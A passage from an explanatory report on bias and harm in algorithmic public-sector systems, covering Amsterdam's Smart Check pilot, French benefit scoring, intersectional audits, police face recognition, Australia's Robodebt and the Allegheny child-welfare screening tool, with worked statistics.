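|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The measures conflict because staff judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants to be worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. When groups differ in this way, no imperfect model can satisfy every measure. If the staff's judgements were themselves biased, every number in the table is inaccurate.

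To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. It gave more weight to Western applicants whom staff had considered worth investigating and to non-Western applicants whom they had not, and less to the opposite cases. This weakened the link between nationality and being labelled worth investigating. In tests on past applications, the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and non-parents grew.

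The city then tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, and the biases reappeared in the opposite direction. (The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse, and from April to July according to the register.)

| | Caseworkers, before the pilot | First version, on past applications | Reweighted version, in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Dutch |
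| Sex wrongly flagged more often | Women | Men, by 14% | Women, by 22% |

Smart Check also led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. Lighthouse thinks the flagging threshold was too low, which would explain the extra flags and would have been easy to fix. Lighthouse had no similarly simple explanation for why the bias reversed.

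Chance may explain some of the reversal. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 12% of the men, a rate 22% higher among women would mean about 117 wrongly flagged women and 96 wrongly flagged men. Even if the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in eight. The project's manager wanted about another year of testing, but by then every wrong flag could mean a real investigation.

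Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The manager said the city couldn't say for certain that the system did not discriminate, and Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have found a biased algorithm very hard to justify. The city estimated spending about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. It has promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

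### France's new model

France's family benefits agency, Cnaf, has gone ahead with a replacement for its 2018 risk-scoring model, which it had earlier told Lighthouse Reports it had never audited for bias. *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données* (2025), the minutes of a Cnaf ethics committee meeting, describes two versions of the new model, both designed to find people whom the agency has overpaid by at least €600 over six months. One version has 17 inputs. The other has 11 and takes account of a 2025 reform under which the agency fills in people's income on their quarterly forms. Cnaf planned to run both until March 2027 and then only the second.

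Cnaf compared the 5% of claimants with the highest scores with claimants in general. Single parents were over-represented among the high scorers. For most groups, the new models differed little from the old one. Committee members asked whether this was indirect discrimination. Cnaf replied that the models contain no inputs for gender or nationality, and that the risk comes from the rules of particular benefits, some of which make errors more likely. That may be true, but it would mean that people whose circumstances complicate their claims face more checks, even if they are no more dishonest than anyone else.

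Correcting a form can also attract attention. Households that twice reported that their pre-filled income was at least €150 too high were 2.9 times as likely to fall into the models' target group. Cnaf says such corrections are rare and usually wrong, so they may be a useful warning sign, but someone who corrects a genuine mistake by the agency leaves the same record.

Cnaf uses the models to find overpayments, not underpayments. Its reason is that claimants or benefit offices eventually correct 90% of underpayments without such a check, compared with 40% of overpayments. The agency also says that the old model accounted for only 5% of its document checks, and that without a model, inspectors might choose cases by biased criteria. Amsterdam's findings about its caseworkers suggest that the concern about bias is reasonable.

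The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net is challenging the scoring before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. In January 2026 Cnaf published the code of its new model, and ten more organisations joined the case. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) says that an internal 2025 Cnaf study recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects. A February court filing by La Quadrature du Net (2026) and the other claimants adds that the study covered both the old and new models. Cnaf defends the new model as ethical by design, and its *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) describes the model as more transparent than its predecessor.

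A Cnaf (2025) working group discussed a more basic alternative, choosing people at random. According to its notes, the Council of Europe has urged governments since 2017 to abandon targeting models, and an agency that keeps one should at least justify it rigorously. Random checks would spread investigations evenly and let agencies measure how common errors are in each group, but they would find fewer errors per check. Based on Rotterdam's figures, 1,000 random checks would uncover about 210 breaches, compared with about 320 for 1,000 checks chosen by the city's model.

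Even when an agency checks claimants at random, its records depend on how it judges what it finds. *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), a report by France's official rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, concludes that claimants' comments have limited influence on the committees that rule on fraud and penalties. It also finds that people accused of fraud have trouble relying on the "right to make a mistake", a French legal principle that protects honest errors. A model trained on those rulings would learn to predict the committees' decisions, which may not reflect what claimants intended.

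One institution's suspicions can also affect another's records. In November 2026 La Quadrature du Net (2026) went to court over agreements that allow French police to request checks on people's benefits through local anti-fraud committees. If benefit offices trained a model on the results, people who had attracted police attention would be over-represented in its data, just as people reported by informants were in Rotterdam's.

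## How do offline and online disadvantages combine?

Police attention, a thin credit file, a disability and insecure housing often affect the same person. Research that examines one disadvantage at a time can miss their combined effect. In the SafeGraph audit, for instance, Coston and colleagues would have missed much of the shortfall in masks if they had checked voters' age but not their race.

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw named this problem intersectionality in a 1989 essay, *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*. One of her examples was a lawsuit that five Black women brought against General Motors in the 1970s. The company had hired no Black women before 1964. During a recession it laid off the newest workers first, so all the Black women hired after 1970 lost their jobs. The court found no sex discrimination because General Motors had employed women before 1964, but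 those women were white. It suggested that the plaintiffs pursue their race claim in another lawsuit against the company, and it refused to let them combine the two claims.

Crenshaw argued that Black women may face the same discrimination as white women, the same discrimination as Black men, both at once, or a kind that neither group experiences. She was writing about how courts and political movements define discrimination. Computer scientists have since borrowed her term, "intersectionality", for the narrower task of checking whether a system treats people with a particular combination of traits worse than others.

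### Why an audit of single traits can pass

Suppose 2,000 people apply for flats, and a landlord's screening software approves half of them. The figures are invented.

| Approved | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 432 of 900 (48%) | 468 of 900 (52%) | 900 of 1,800 (50%) |
| Black | 68 of 100 (68%) | 32 of 100 (32%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Everyone | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) |

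An auditor who compares approval rates by sex alone or by race alone finds no gap. Yet the software approves only 32% of Black women, compared with 68% of Black men. White applicants outnumber Black applicants nine to one, so a four-point lead for white women over white men cancels out this 36-point gap in the comparison by sex.

The computer scientist Michael Kearns and colleagues called this "fairness gerrymandering" in a 2018 paper, *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Auditors could check every combination of traits to catch it, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and ten yes-or-no traits already produce 1,024. If an auditor tested each one at the usual 5% significance level, even a perfectly fair system would fail about 51 of the tests by chance.

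Kearns and colleagues proposed training a second model to search for the group with the largest gap. They proved that in the worst case this search is as hard as a learning problem with no known efficient solution, but ordinary learning methods worked in their experiments. Their measure multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population, so that chance results in tiny groups do not dominate. In the table, Black women are 18 points below the overall approval rate and make up 5% of applicants, so their score is 0.9 points. Because of this weighting, a system can treat a very small group terribly and still score well.

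Combined groups become small very quickly. Take 10,000 people, of whom 50% are women, 13% belong to an ethnic minority, 10% are disabled and 20% are poor. If these traits were independent, the number of people with all four would be

10,000 × 0.50 × 0.13 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 13

Suppose each of these 13 women has a 20% chance of being wrongly refused by a system, compared with 10% for everyone else. There is a 23% chance that the system would wrongly refuse at most one of the 13. The auditor would then see an error rate of 8% or less and conclude that the system treats them slightly better than average.

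These disadvantages are rarely independent in practice. If 40% of the disabled people were poor instead of 20%, the number of people with all four disadvantages would double to 26. That group would be a little easier to study, but it would still be so small that researchers may learn more from complaints and interviews than from error rates.

### Face recognition

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, the best-known study of how error rates differ for people with combined traits, in 2018. They tested systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classify a person's gender from a photograph. The photographs showed 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. Microsoft's system misclassified 10.7% of women, 12.9% of darker-skinned people and 20.8% of darker-skinned women, but no lighter-skinned men. IBM's system had the highest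 error rate, 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.3% for lighter-skinned men. All three companies soon improved their systems, and when Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test, the error rate for darker-skinned women was 1.5% for Microsoft and 17% for IBM.

These figures are now old, and they concern guessing someone's gender rather than recognising who they are. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of face recognition in 2019. Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of ‘bias’ in facial biometrics* says that NIST advised caution about drawing conclusions from Buolamwini's research, but NIST too found that some algorithms were less accurate for women and people with darker skin. Of NIST's current tests, the most similar to Gender Shades is its evaluation of software that estimates age. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation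 update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the May 2026 results show demographic gaps narrowing among the newest algorithms.

In recognition, large gaps remain in some systems that are in use. British police search about 19 million custody photographs with an algorithm made by the company Cognitec, and run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes an official test of this algorithm. The laboratory took photographs of 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. In some searches it left the volunteer's own picture out of the database, so any match that scored above the threshold was a false positive. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rates were:

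| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.0% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Black | 9.9% | 0.4% | 5.5% |
| White | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.04% |
| Everyone | 3.8% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

The algorithm rarely made this mistake with Black men or white women, although the totals alone suggest a problem with Black people in general and a smaller one with women. We also can't predict the rate for Black women by adding an effect of race to an effect of sex, since Asian women had a lower rate than Asian men, though that difference could be due to chance.

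At a threshold of 0.9, the algorithm produced no false positives but missed more true matches. It found 91.9% of the people who were in the database, down from 99.0%, and only 83.0% of Black men, the lowest rate for any combination of ethnicity and sex. The Home Office says that the police setting finds over 99% of true matches. In the laboratory's test, the algorithm reached that rate only at a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use the one known to be biased.

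Who the police search for also affects who is wrongly matched. The laboratory calculated the share of wrong top matches from each group at a threshold of 0.7, assuming the search photographs had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as people arrested in England and Wales. Black women are about 1% of those arrested but would be 9% of the wrong top matches, while white men are 69% of those arrested and would be 29%. The actual shares will differ because the laboratory's database, unlike the real one, held equal numbers of each group. But the calculation shows how two disadvantages can multiply. Police contact puts someone's picture in the database, and a less accurate algorithm then makes her more likely to appear as a suspect in an unrelated case.

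Newer algorithms can do better. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that the police's intended replacement, made by Idemia, can be set so that it is accurate and its error rates do not differ significantly between groups. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers software that scans crowds for people on a watchlist. It found no significant differences between groups at a threshold that some police deployments have used, but did find significant differences at a slightly lower threshold.

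A finding of no significant difference is weak reassurance when errors are rare. At the higher threshold, only three volunteers set off a false alert, even with a watchlist of 180,000 faces: an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman. If the system treated everyone alike, there would be about a one in five chance that none of the three were white, so the result is consistent with either a fair or an unfair system.

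NIST has enough photographs to examine three traits together. In *Face Recognition*, a set of slides from June 2026, NIST's Grother (2026) gives results for an algorithm from March 2023. It wrongly matched two different Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons, and two different Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72. The gap matters even more when police or shops search a whole database. If each comparison carries a false match rate f, the chance of at least one false match among N people is

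1 − (1 − f)^N

With 100 people from the searcher's target group in the database, that comes to about 0.6% for the Polish men and 75% for the Nigerian women. Grother notes that some algorithms do not follow this formula, because their false positive rate hardly rises as the database grows.

Training data are one likely cause. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false positive rates can differ between groups even with good photographs, perhaps because the training images include too few people from some groups. Some Chinese algorithms have low false positive rates for Chinese faces, which fits this explanation. Missed matches depend more on photography, such as poor lighting for dark skin or a camera that staff don't adjust for very tall or short people.

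The Home Office says a trained operator and an investigating officer check every possible match, and that police must look for other evidence. These checks can fail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed the suspect was not pregnant.

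### How one shortage leads to another

One disadvantage can also cause another. Suppose a man loses his flat and can no longer pay for his phone. Without the phone he can't receive the code that unlocks his email, and without email he can't open the government account he needs to claim help with housing. He then has no recent address, phone bill or online account to prove who he is. Each step leaves fewer traces for the next system that assesses him.

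*Digital Inequalities 3.0*, a review by sociologists, describes a "digital inequality stack", whose layers must all work before someone can benefit from being online. What will help depends on how the gaps overlap. Suppose a service requires a device, an email address, a phone number and proof of identity, and that 90% of people have each one. If the gaps are unrelated, only 66% of people (0.9⁴) have all four, and giving a free device to everyone who lacks one would raise that to 73%. If the same 10% of people lack everything, 90% can use the service, but free devices alone would not enable any of the others to use it.

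Allmann and Radu (2023), in *Digital footprints as barriers to accessing e‐government services*, studied people with limited digital skills who sought help at a UK public library. They found that online public services require a verifiable digital footprint spread across several public and commercial platforms. A person with a working computer and a helper may still be unable to apply because she lacks the accounts and records on other platforms that would confirm her identity.

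Allmann and Radu call the result a double disadvantage. First, the barriers that leave someone without a footprint are largely invisible to the services that require one. A service that counts completed applications, for example, may never record the person who gave up at the email step. Second, people who build a sufficient footprint have to maintain it for years. Someone who opens accounts to claim a benefit has to remember the passwords and update contact details on each account. If a helper enters their own phone number to get past a security check, the claim may go through, but the claimant could be locked out the next time.

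Fieldwork in one library can show how people get stuck but not how many do, and it misses people who never go to a library for help. A nationally representative survey of more than 2,000 people in the UK suggests the problem extends beyond a few libraries. According to Public Sector Executive, the survey found that a significant number still depend heavily on outside support to use services such as Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit.

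### Do skills matter more than circumstances?

The surveys that Lutz reviews seem to contradict this account, because skills, uses and attitudes predicted people's gains from the internet better than demographic traits did. Even the effect of age is unclear. One study found that older people reported more benefits and more harms, while another found that age either reduced benefits or had no effect on them.

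This is good evidence that people with the same background can have very different experiences online, and that teaching skills might help some of them. But background may still matter, because it may determine who has the skills. Suppose 80% of better-off people and 30% of poor people have good digital skills, and that 60% of skilled people save money online, compared with 20% of unskilled people. Then 52% of better-off people would save money online, compared with 32% of poor people.

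| | Better-off | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled people who save money | 60% | 60% |
| Unskilled people who save money | 20% | 20% |
| Everyone who saves money | 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52% | 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32% |

In a statistical model that includes both skills and income, skills will have a large effect and income none, even though poor people are 20 percentage points less likely to benefit. Lutz also reports that inequalities in access and skills generally mirror existing social inequalities, as this explanation requires.

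Government services may differ from shopping or looking up health advice, too. *Improving Digital Inclusion in E-government Services in the European Union*, a review of 76 articles, finds that most of the factors that help or hinder people's use of online public services are socio-demographic, most commonly age, education, digital skills and income. The review counts skills as a socio-demographic factor, so its result conflicts with the survey evidence less than it first appears. It also counts how often articles mention a factor, which doesn't measure how strong the factor's effect is. Still, people can choose whether to look for bargains online but may have little choice about using a benefits office's website, and digital skills won't provide an identity document they don't have.

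### Two Australian projects

In *Exclusion by design*, Park and Humphry (2019) examined how social, digital and data exclusion overlapped in two Australian welfare projects. One was Nadia, a talking avatar that the National Disability Insurance Agency planned to use to give disabled people information and support. The other was a debt collection scheme known as Robodebt. They argue that Robodebt reinforced the welfare service's punitive policies from the design stage, whereas Nadia could have been more inclusive but ran into trouble when the agency tried to introduce it.

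Nadia's designers wanted it to understand ordinary speech and respond to a client's emotions. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) explains that Nadia had to keep learning from many of the scheme's clients to become accurate. Disabled people would therefore have had to put up with its mistakes before it could serve them well. The agency never took Nadia beyond a pilot, because a single wrong decision might disrupt someone's ability to live a normal life. *The Automated Welfare State* supports the agency's caution, while Park and Humphry emphasise the benefits that people missed. Today's language models learn to converse from general text, so a new Nadia would need far less practice on clients. However, a wrong answer about someone's care could do just as much harm.

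### How Robodebt invented debts

Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency, pays benefits fortnightly and reduces them when people earn money. It checked recipients' reported earnings against tax records, which often gave only a total for the year. Its Robodebt scheme divided that total by 26 and assumed the person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

Suppose a man earns 1,000 Australian dollars in each of 13 fortnights, then loses his job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights of the year. He correctly reports that he earned nothing while on benefits.

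| Income per fortnight | While working | While on benefits | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he earned | $1,000 | $0 | $13,000 |
| What averaging shows | $500 | $500 | $13,000 |

He now appears to have hidden $500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150, he would seem to have been overpaid by $175 each fortnight and to owe $2,275. The whole debt is an error, even though both sets of records are accurate.

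Averaging is a crude form of imputation that fills a gap with the mean. It works for people who earn the same amount all year. But many people claim benefits because their income has just changed, and casual and seasonal workers' earnings vary throughout the year, so the method was most likely to fail for people on benefits. A more sophisticated model might have produced better estimates, but no model could have recovered the true fortnightly figures from an annual total.

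The agency also made recipients responsible for correcting the error. According to the case study *Robodebt*, people had to produce documents for income earned years earlier, and if they failed to comply, the agency recovered the supposed overpayment. Other disadvantages would have made it harder to comply. Someone who has moved house several times may have lost old payslips, a former employer may have closed, and a person without reliable internet may not see the demand in time.

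*The Automated Welfare State* says that external tribunals corrected only 0.05% of erroneous robodebts, and only for people with the resources or social connections to pursue a case. It contrasts Robodebt with a Swedish student benefits scheme, where staff explained how they had calculated a student's income and let the student correct mistakes immediately.

According to the case study, the scheme affected more than a million people. The New Daily (2026) reports that it wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of owing money between 2015 and 2019. Some went without food, and some took their own lives. None of these accounts breaks down the victims by disability, housing or internet access, so we can't tell from them how much each disadvantage added. Better access would not have prevented the false debts, because they came from the method of calculation.

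### The courts and the compensation

The Federal Court of Australia declared the Robodebt scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to settle a class action in 2020. When Justice Murphy approved the settlement in 2021, he called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration" that should have been obvious to the senior officials and minister in charge. In 2023 a royal commission described it as a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (InDaily, *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement*, 2025).

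Victims received about $112 million in payments from the first settlement, which the government distributed in 2022. News reports often value that settlement at more than $1.8 billion, but this figure consists mostly of money the government refunded and debts it cancelled. SBS reports that the royal commission then uncovered information that the first settlement had not taken into account. The victims' lawyers appealed in September 2024.

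The Federal Court approved a new Robodebt class action settlement on 23 June 2026. It includes $475 million in compensation, $13.5 million in legal costs and up to $60 million to run the payment scheme, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 claimants will share the compensation, an average of $3,800 each. They can choose a fixed payment, due between October 2026 and March 2027, or an individual assessment, for which payments should start in mid-2028. The New Daily puts the total cost of Robodebt to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

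Claimants had to register to receive anything, and late registration closed on 15 May 2026. The government sent notices by post, email or text message, or to people's online government accounts. The scheme had wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people, but far fewer registered. Some of those who didn't register may have been ineligible or uninterested, but anyone who had changed address, phone number and email since 2019 could easily have missed the notice.

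## What did Virginia Eubanks find, and what has later evidence shown?

Under Robodebt, welfare recipients had to prove that a computer was wrong. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks described a similar burden in the United States. Her book examines three systems: one that processed benefit claims in Indiana, one that ranks homeless people in Los Angeles, and one that scores families reported to child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

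Eubanks started her interviews with poor and working-class families who felt targeted by the systems, rather than with officials and developers, according to Harvard Law School. Such interviews can't show how many people a system harms or whether they would have fared better without it. In child welfare, researchers have since tried to measure both.

### The digital poorhouse

Eubanks calls the result a "digital poorhouse", which she defines as "an invisible institution that profiles, polices and punishes the poor". The original poorhouses were a last resort for orphans, disabled people and others with no means of support. In *Let Them Eat Efficiency*, a review of the book for Issues in Science and Technology, Stephanie Wykstra writes that the first poorhouse in the United States opened in Boston in 1662 and that they became common in the 1800s. Eubanks argues that in this period Americans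 decided public services should first judge whether a person deserves help.

In *Algorithms Designed to Fight Poverty Can Actually Make It Worse*, an article for Scientific American, Eubanks traces the data back to the "scientific charity" movement of the same century. Josephine Shaw Lowell, one of its leaders, argued in 1884 that giving relief without a moral investigation encouraged idleness. Caseworkers therefore checked people's stories with neighbours, shopkeepers, doctors and clergy, and produced a large number of records about the poor. The movement claimed to be neutral but refused aid to newly freed African Americans, which is one reason Eubanks distrusts claims that software is neutral.

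Eubanks links the adoption of computers in welfare offices to a fall in the share of poor Americans receiving aid. In 1973 nearly half of Americans below the poverty line received federal aid. A decade later, after welfare offices had adopted electronic databases, 30% did. Eubanks writes that "the revolt against welfare rights birthed the digital poorhouse", so she sees the technology as a tool of an existing political backlash. The figures fit that account, but they can't show how much the databases contributed to the fall, because politicians were also cutting benefits in those years.

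### Indiana's benefit claims

At the end of 2006 Indiana's governor, Mitch Daniels, announced a $1.16 billion contract with a group of companies, including IBM, to automate and privatise decisions about who qualified for welfare. Until then, each family had a caseworker at a local office. The new system sent calls to whichever call centre worker was free and encouraged people to apply online, although nearly half of low-income families had no internet access.

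The state had not digitised decades of paper files, so people already receiving benefits had to submit all their documents again. Some faxed them in, but the documents disappeared. The system could not distinguish honest mistakes or officials' errors from attempted fraud, so a forgotten signature could count against an applicant. One woman who lost her benefits could not get insulin for seven months.

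Indiana issued a million denials in three years, 54% more than in the previous three, or about 350,000 more. These figures don't measure how many denials were wrong. The recession that began in late 2007 may have led more people to apply, which would have raised the number of denials under any system. But many of those who lost benefits were eligible, according to Wykstra's review.

This was mainly an administrative failure, not a bad prediction. The records the system lacked existed on paper, but the state chose to make applicants replace them and to count any missing record against the applicant. Daniels cancelled the contract in 2009, and Indiana sued IBM the next year. In 2017 a court awarded the state $78 million in damages, and IBM appealed.

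### Los Angeles's housing scores

Los Angeles adopted its "coordinated entry" system in 2013. Homeless people answer a survey about matters such as mental health crises, drug use and self-harm, and give their name, date of birth and social security number. One algorithm gives each person a score, and a higher score means a more urgent need for care. A second algorithm then matches people with housing for which they may be eligible.

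The old system was haphazard and sometimes favoured the people best able to cope. The new one may well choose better, but it can't create more housing, however accurate its scores are. Eubanks reports that 75% of homeless people in South Los Angeles remained unsheltered. She blames this on residents' unwillingness to pay for enough housing, which is a failure of policy.

The city also keeps people's survey answers for years, even if it never houses them, and Eubanks warns that police could use the answers to treat homeless people as criminals. Someone who fears this may hide her drug use, and would then get a lower score and a worse chance of a home.

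### How the Allegheny tool works

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) describe it as the first automated model to help child protection staff decide which reports to investigate.

State staff first sort each report, known as a referral. The law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse. The county can choose whether to investigate the other referrals, which mostly concern neglect and made up about 85% of those Rittenhouse and colleagues studied. The tool affects only this choice.

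A staff member called a screener looks up everyone in the household in the county's data warehouse, which holds records from dozens of public programmes, including child protection, the courts, the jail, mental health services, the benefits office and schools. The screener then runs the tool. For each child, it estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. Race is not an input. The developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 referrals, with 800 facts available about each.

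The tool turns each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and uses the highest score in the household. What the screener sees depends on that score and the children's ages, as the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains in a research review.

| Highest score | Children in the household | What the screener sees | Default decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | At least one under 16 | "High-risk protocol", without a number | Investigate |
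| 1 to 12 | All aged 7 or over | "Low-risk protocol", without a number | Don't investigate |
| Any other case | | The score | None |

Supervisors can override either default. An early study found that they overrode about a quarter of the high-risk defaults. Investigators never see the score, so it shouldn't influence what they conclude about a family.

The score is a rank but is easily misread as a probability. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, report the probabilities for a similar tool in Colorado. A child with a score of 15 out of 20 had a 14% chance of removal within two years. At the top score of 20, the chance was 48%, so slightly more than half of those children would not be removed in that time. They report an AUC of 0.76 for the Colorado tool and 0.72 for Allegheny's.

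### The objection about private care

Eubanks objects that the warehouse mostly records dealings with public services. It misses care that wealthier families pay for themselves, as in the earlier example of two parents who sought help with drinking. Families told Eubanks that the system confused "parenting while poor with poor parenting". The tool may also miss abuse in middle-class homes because of the same gap.

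Eubanks also objects to using a child's removal from home as the outcome to predict, because removal is a decision by an agency and a court and may not reflect what happened to the child. The first version of the tool also predicted whether someone would report the family again, which depends on the family's neighbours and teachers. The county later dropped that prediction because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

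The county consulted residents, paid attention to racial bias and published a good deal about how the tool works. Eubanks does not accuse it of carelessness, and she calls the tool the best case for this kind of modelling. But she also told an interviewer that the tool was "one of the most dangerous things I've ever seen".

The county defends the tool mainly by comparing it with what it replaced. Screeners could already look up the same records, but they had too little time to make sense of them all and often disagreed. They investigated almost half of the lowest-risk referrals and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. These figures depend on the tool's own risk scores. Even if the county abandoned the tool, though, screeners would still be reading files that contain more about poor families than about rich ones.

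A 2020 study by the tool's developers and colleagues partly addresses the objection about the label by comparing scores with injuries treated in hospital. Contemporary Pediatrics reports that children with high scores had abuse-related injuries at a rate of 2.0 per 1,000, compared with 0.2 for those with low scores. Scores had no link with cancer, which suggests that they do not simply identify children who see doctors more. The tool therefore predicts some real harm, not only the agency's decisions. But doctors' judgements can be biased too. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite studies suggesting that doctors are more likely to report possible abuse when a child is Black and to miss it when a child is white. The 2020 study also does not show whether a family that uses public services scores higher than an equally safe family that pays privately.

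### Did the tool narrow the racial gap?

Eubanks argued that most of the racial disparity arose before screening, in which families people reported. People in Allegheny County reported Black families three times as often as white ones, and biracial families four times as often. A 2010 study found that screeners sent investigators in 69% of cases involving Black or biracial children and 65% of those involving white children. Eubanks feared that a tool that limited screeners' discretion would make it harder for them to correct for the community's prejudice.

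Rittenhouse and colleagues found a larger gap at the screening stage. They examined 79,725 referrals, nearly all for neglect, from January 2010 to September 2019. Before the county introduced the tool, it was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving only white children. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points, or 31%, smaller.

Two of the three researchers, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract to the county and still work with the county on other projects. They also have interests in a data analytics company. These ties, which they disclose in the paper, are a reason to look closely at how they reached their results.

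For screening, the researchers compared the racial gap before and after the tool was introduced. A change that affected all families equally, such as a shortage of investigators, would not alter the gap, but one that affected Black and white families differently could be mistaken for an effect of the tool. The opioid crisis, for example, mostly affected white communities. The researchers therefore adjusted for drug and alcohol concerns, the type of allegation, who reported it and the children's ages. With those adjustments, the gap among referrals with similar risk scores fell by 3.1 points, or 48%, from 6.4 points before the tool.

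The overall gap fell sharply in the year the tool arrived, then grew again. It stayed smaller among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, where the tool had cut a 9.2-point gap by 6.0 points. The county usually investigates those referrals by default, so the default rule probably matters more than showing screeners the score.

To study removals, the researchers could use difference-in-differences, a stronger method that adds a comparison group, in this case abuse referrals. The county has to investigate all of these, so the tool could not affect which ones were investigated. If the racial gap in removals had narrowed equally for abuse and neglect referrals, the cause would probably be something other than the tool. The figures below show, in percentage points, how much more often referrals involving Black children were followed by a removal within three months.

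| Type of referral | Gap before the tool | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect (tool used) | 3.5 | −1.8 |
| Abuse (tool not used) | 2.6 | −0.1 |
| Difference between the changes | | −1.7 |

The last row shows the tool's estimated effect, a reduction of 1.7 points, or 48% of the original gap for neglect. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 3.5 points to an increase of about 0.1, so the estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The method also assumes that, without the tool, the racial gaps for abuse and neglect would have changed by the same amount.

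The gap could have narrowed even if just as many Black families lost children. Investigators don't see the score, so the tool can affect removals only by changing which families they visit. Some of the change seems to come from more investigations of high-risk white families. Cases in which the county closed a referral and a child entered foster care within six months fell by 22% among white families and 11% among Black families.

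Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell by 18% in both groups, which suggests that screeners were choosing cases better. However, among the highest-risk referrals, more investigations ended without a child entering foster care. All these measures depend on decisions by the agency or the courts, so they can't resolve Eubanks's objection that the tool learns to predict those decisions.

Other evaluations broadly agree about race, though their evidence is weaker. The county's summary of a Stanford University study, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), reports that the screening gap shrank by 32%, but does not mark the result as statistically significant. It also reports that the county investigated more high-risk children and fewer low-risk ones. An earlier evaluation by the same team, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), found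 that accuracy may have fallen slightly on one measure. The county's 2024 review still reports that the removal gap fell by 73%, a figure from a draft of the study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, although the published version gives 48%.

GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that the tool's recommendations were more racially unequal than the decisions workers made with its help. This appears to contradict all of the findings above. Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that the county never meant the tool to work alone. Their result is compatible with GroupLens' because they compared workers' decisions before and after the tool was introduced, while GroupLens compared the tool alone with workers using it.

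The human override therefore matters, but evidence on how well it works is mixed. During the tool's first year, a fault made it display some wrong scores. Screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which they couldn't see, better than the wrong ones on their screens. But in later interviews, screeners said they didn't know which data the tool used or how it weighed them. Some reran it with slightly different details to try to find out. Some also felt pressure to follow the score, or were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree.

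### Two randomised trials

Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial, which avoids having to guess what would have happened without a tool. It covered 4,681 children in a Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. A computer decided at random whether the team discussing a family could see the family's scores. The county had no default rule, and teams could ignore the scores. Vaithianathan and her colleagues built this tool too, and the trial was part of a research programme that she and Putnam-Hornstein lead, but neither is an author of the study.

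Later hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. If the scores had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also improved slightly, and that result was barely significant at the usual 5% level.

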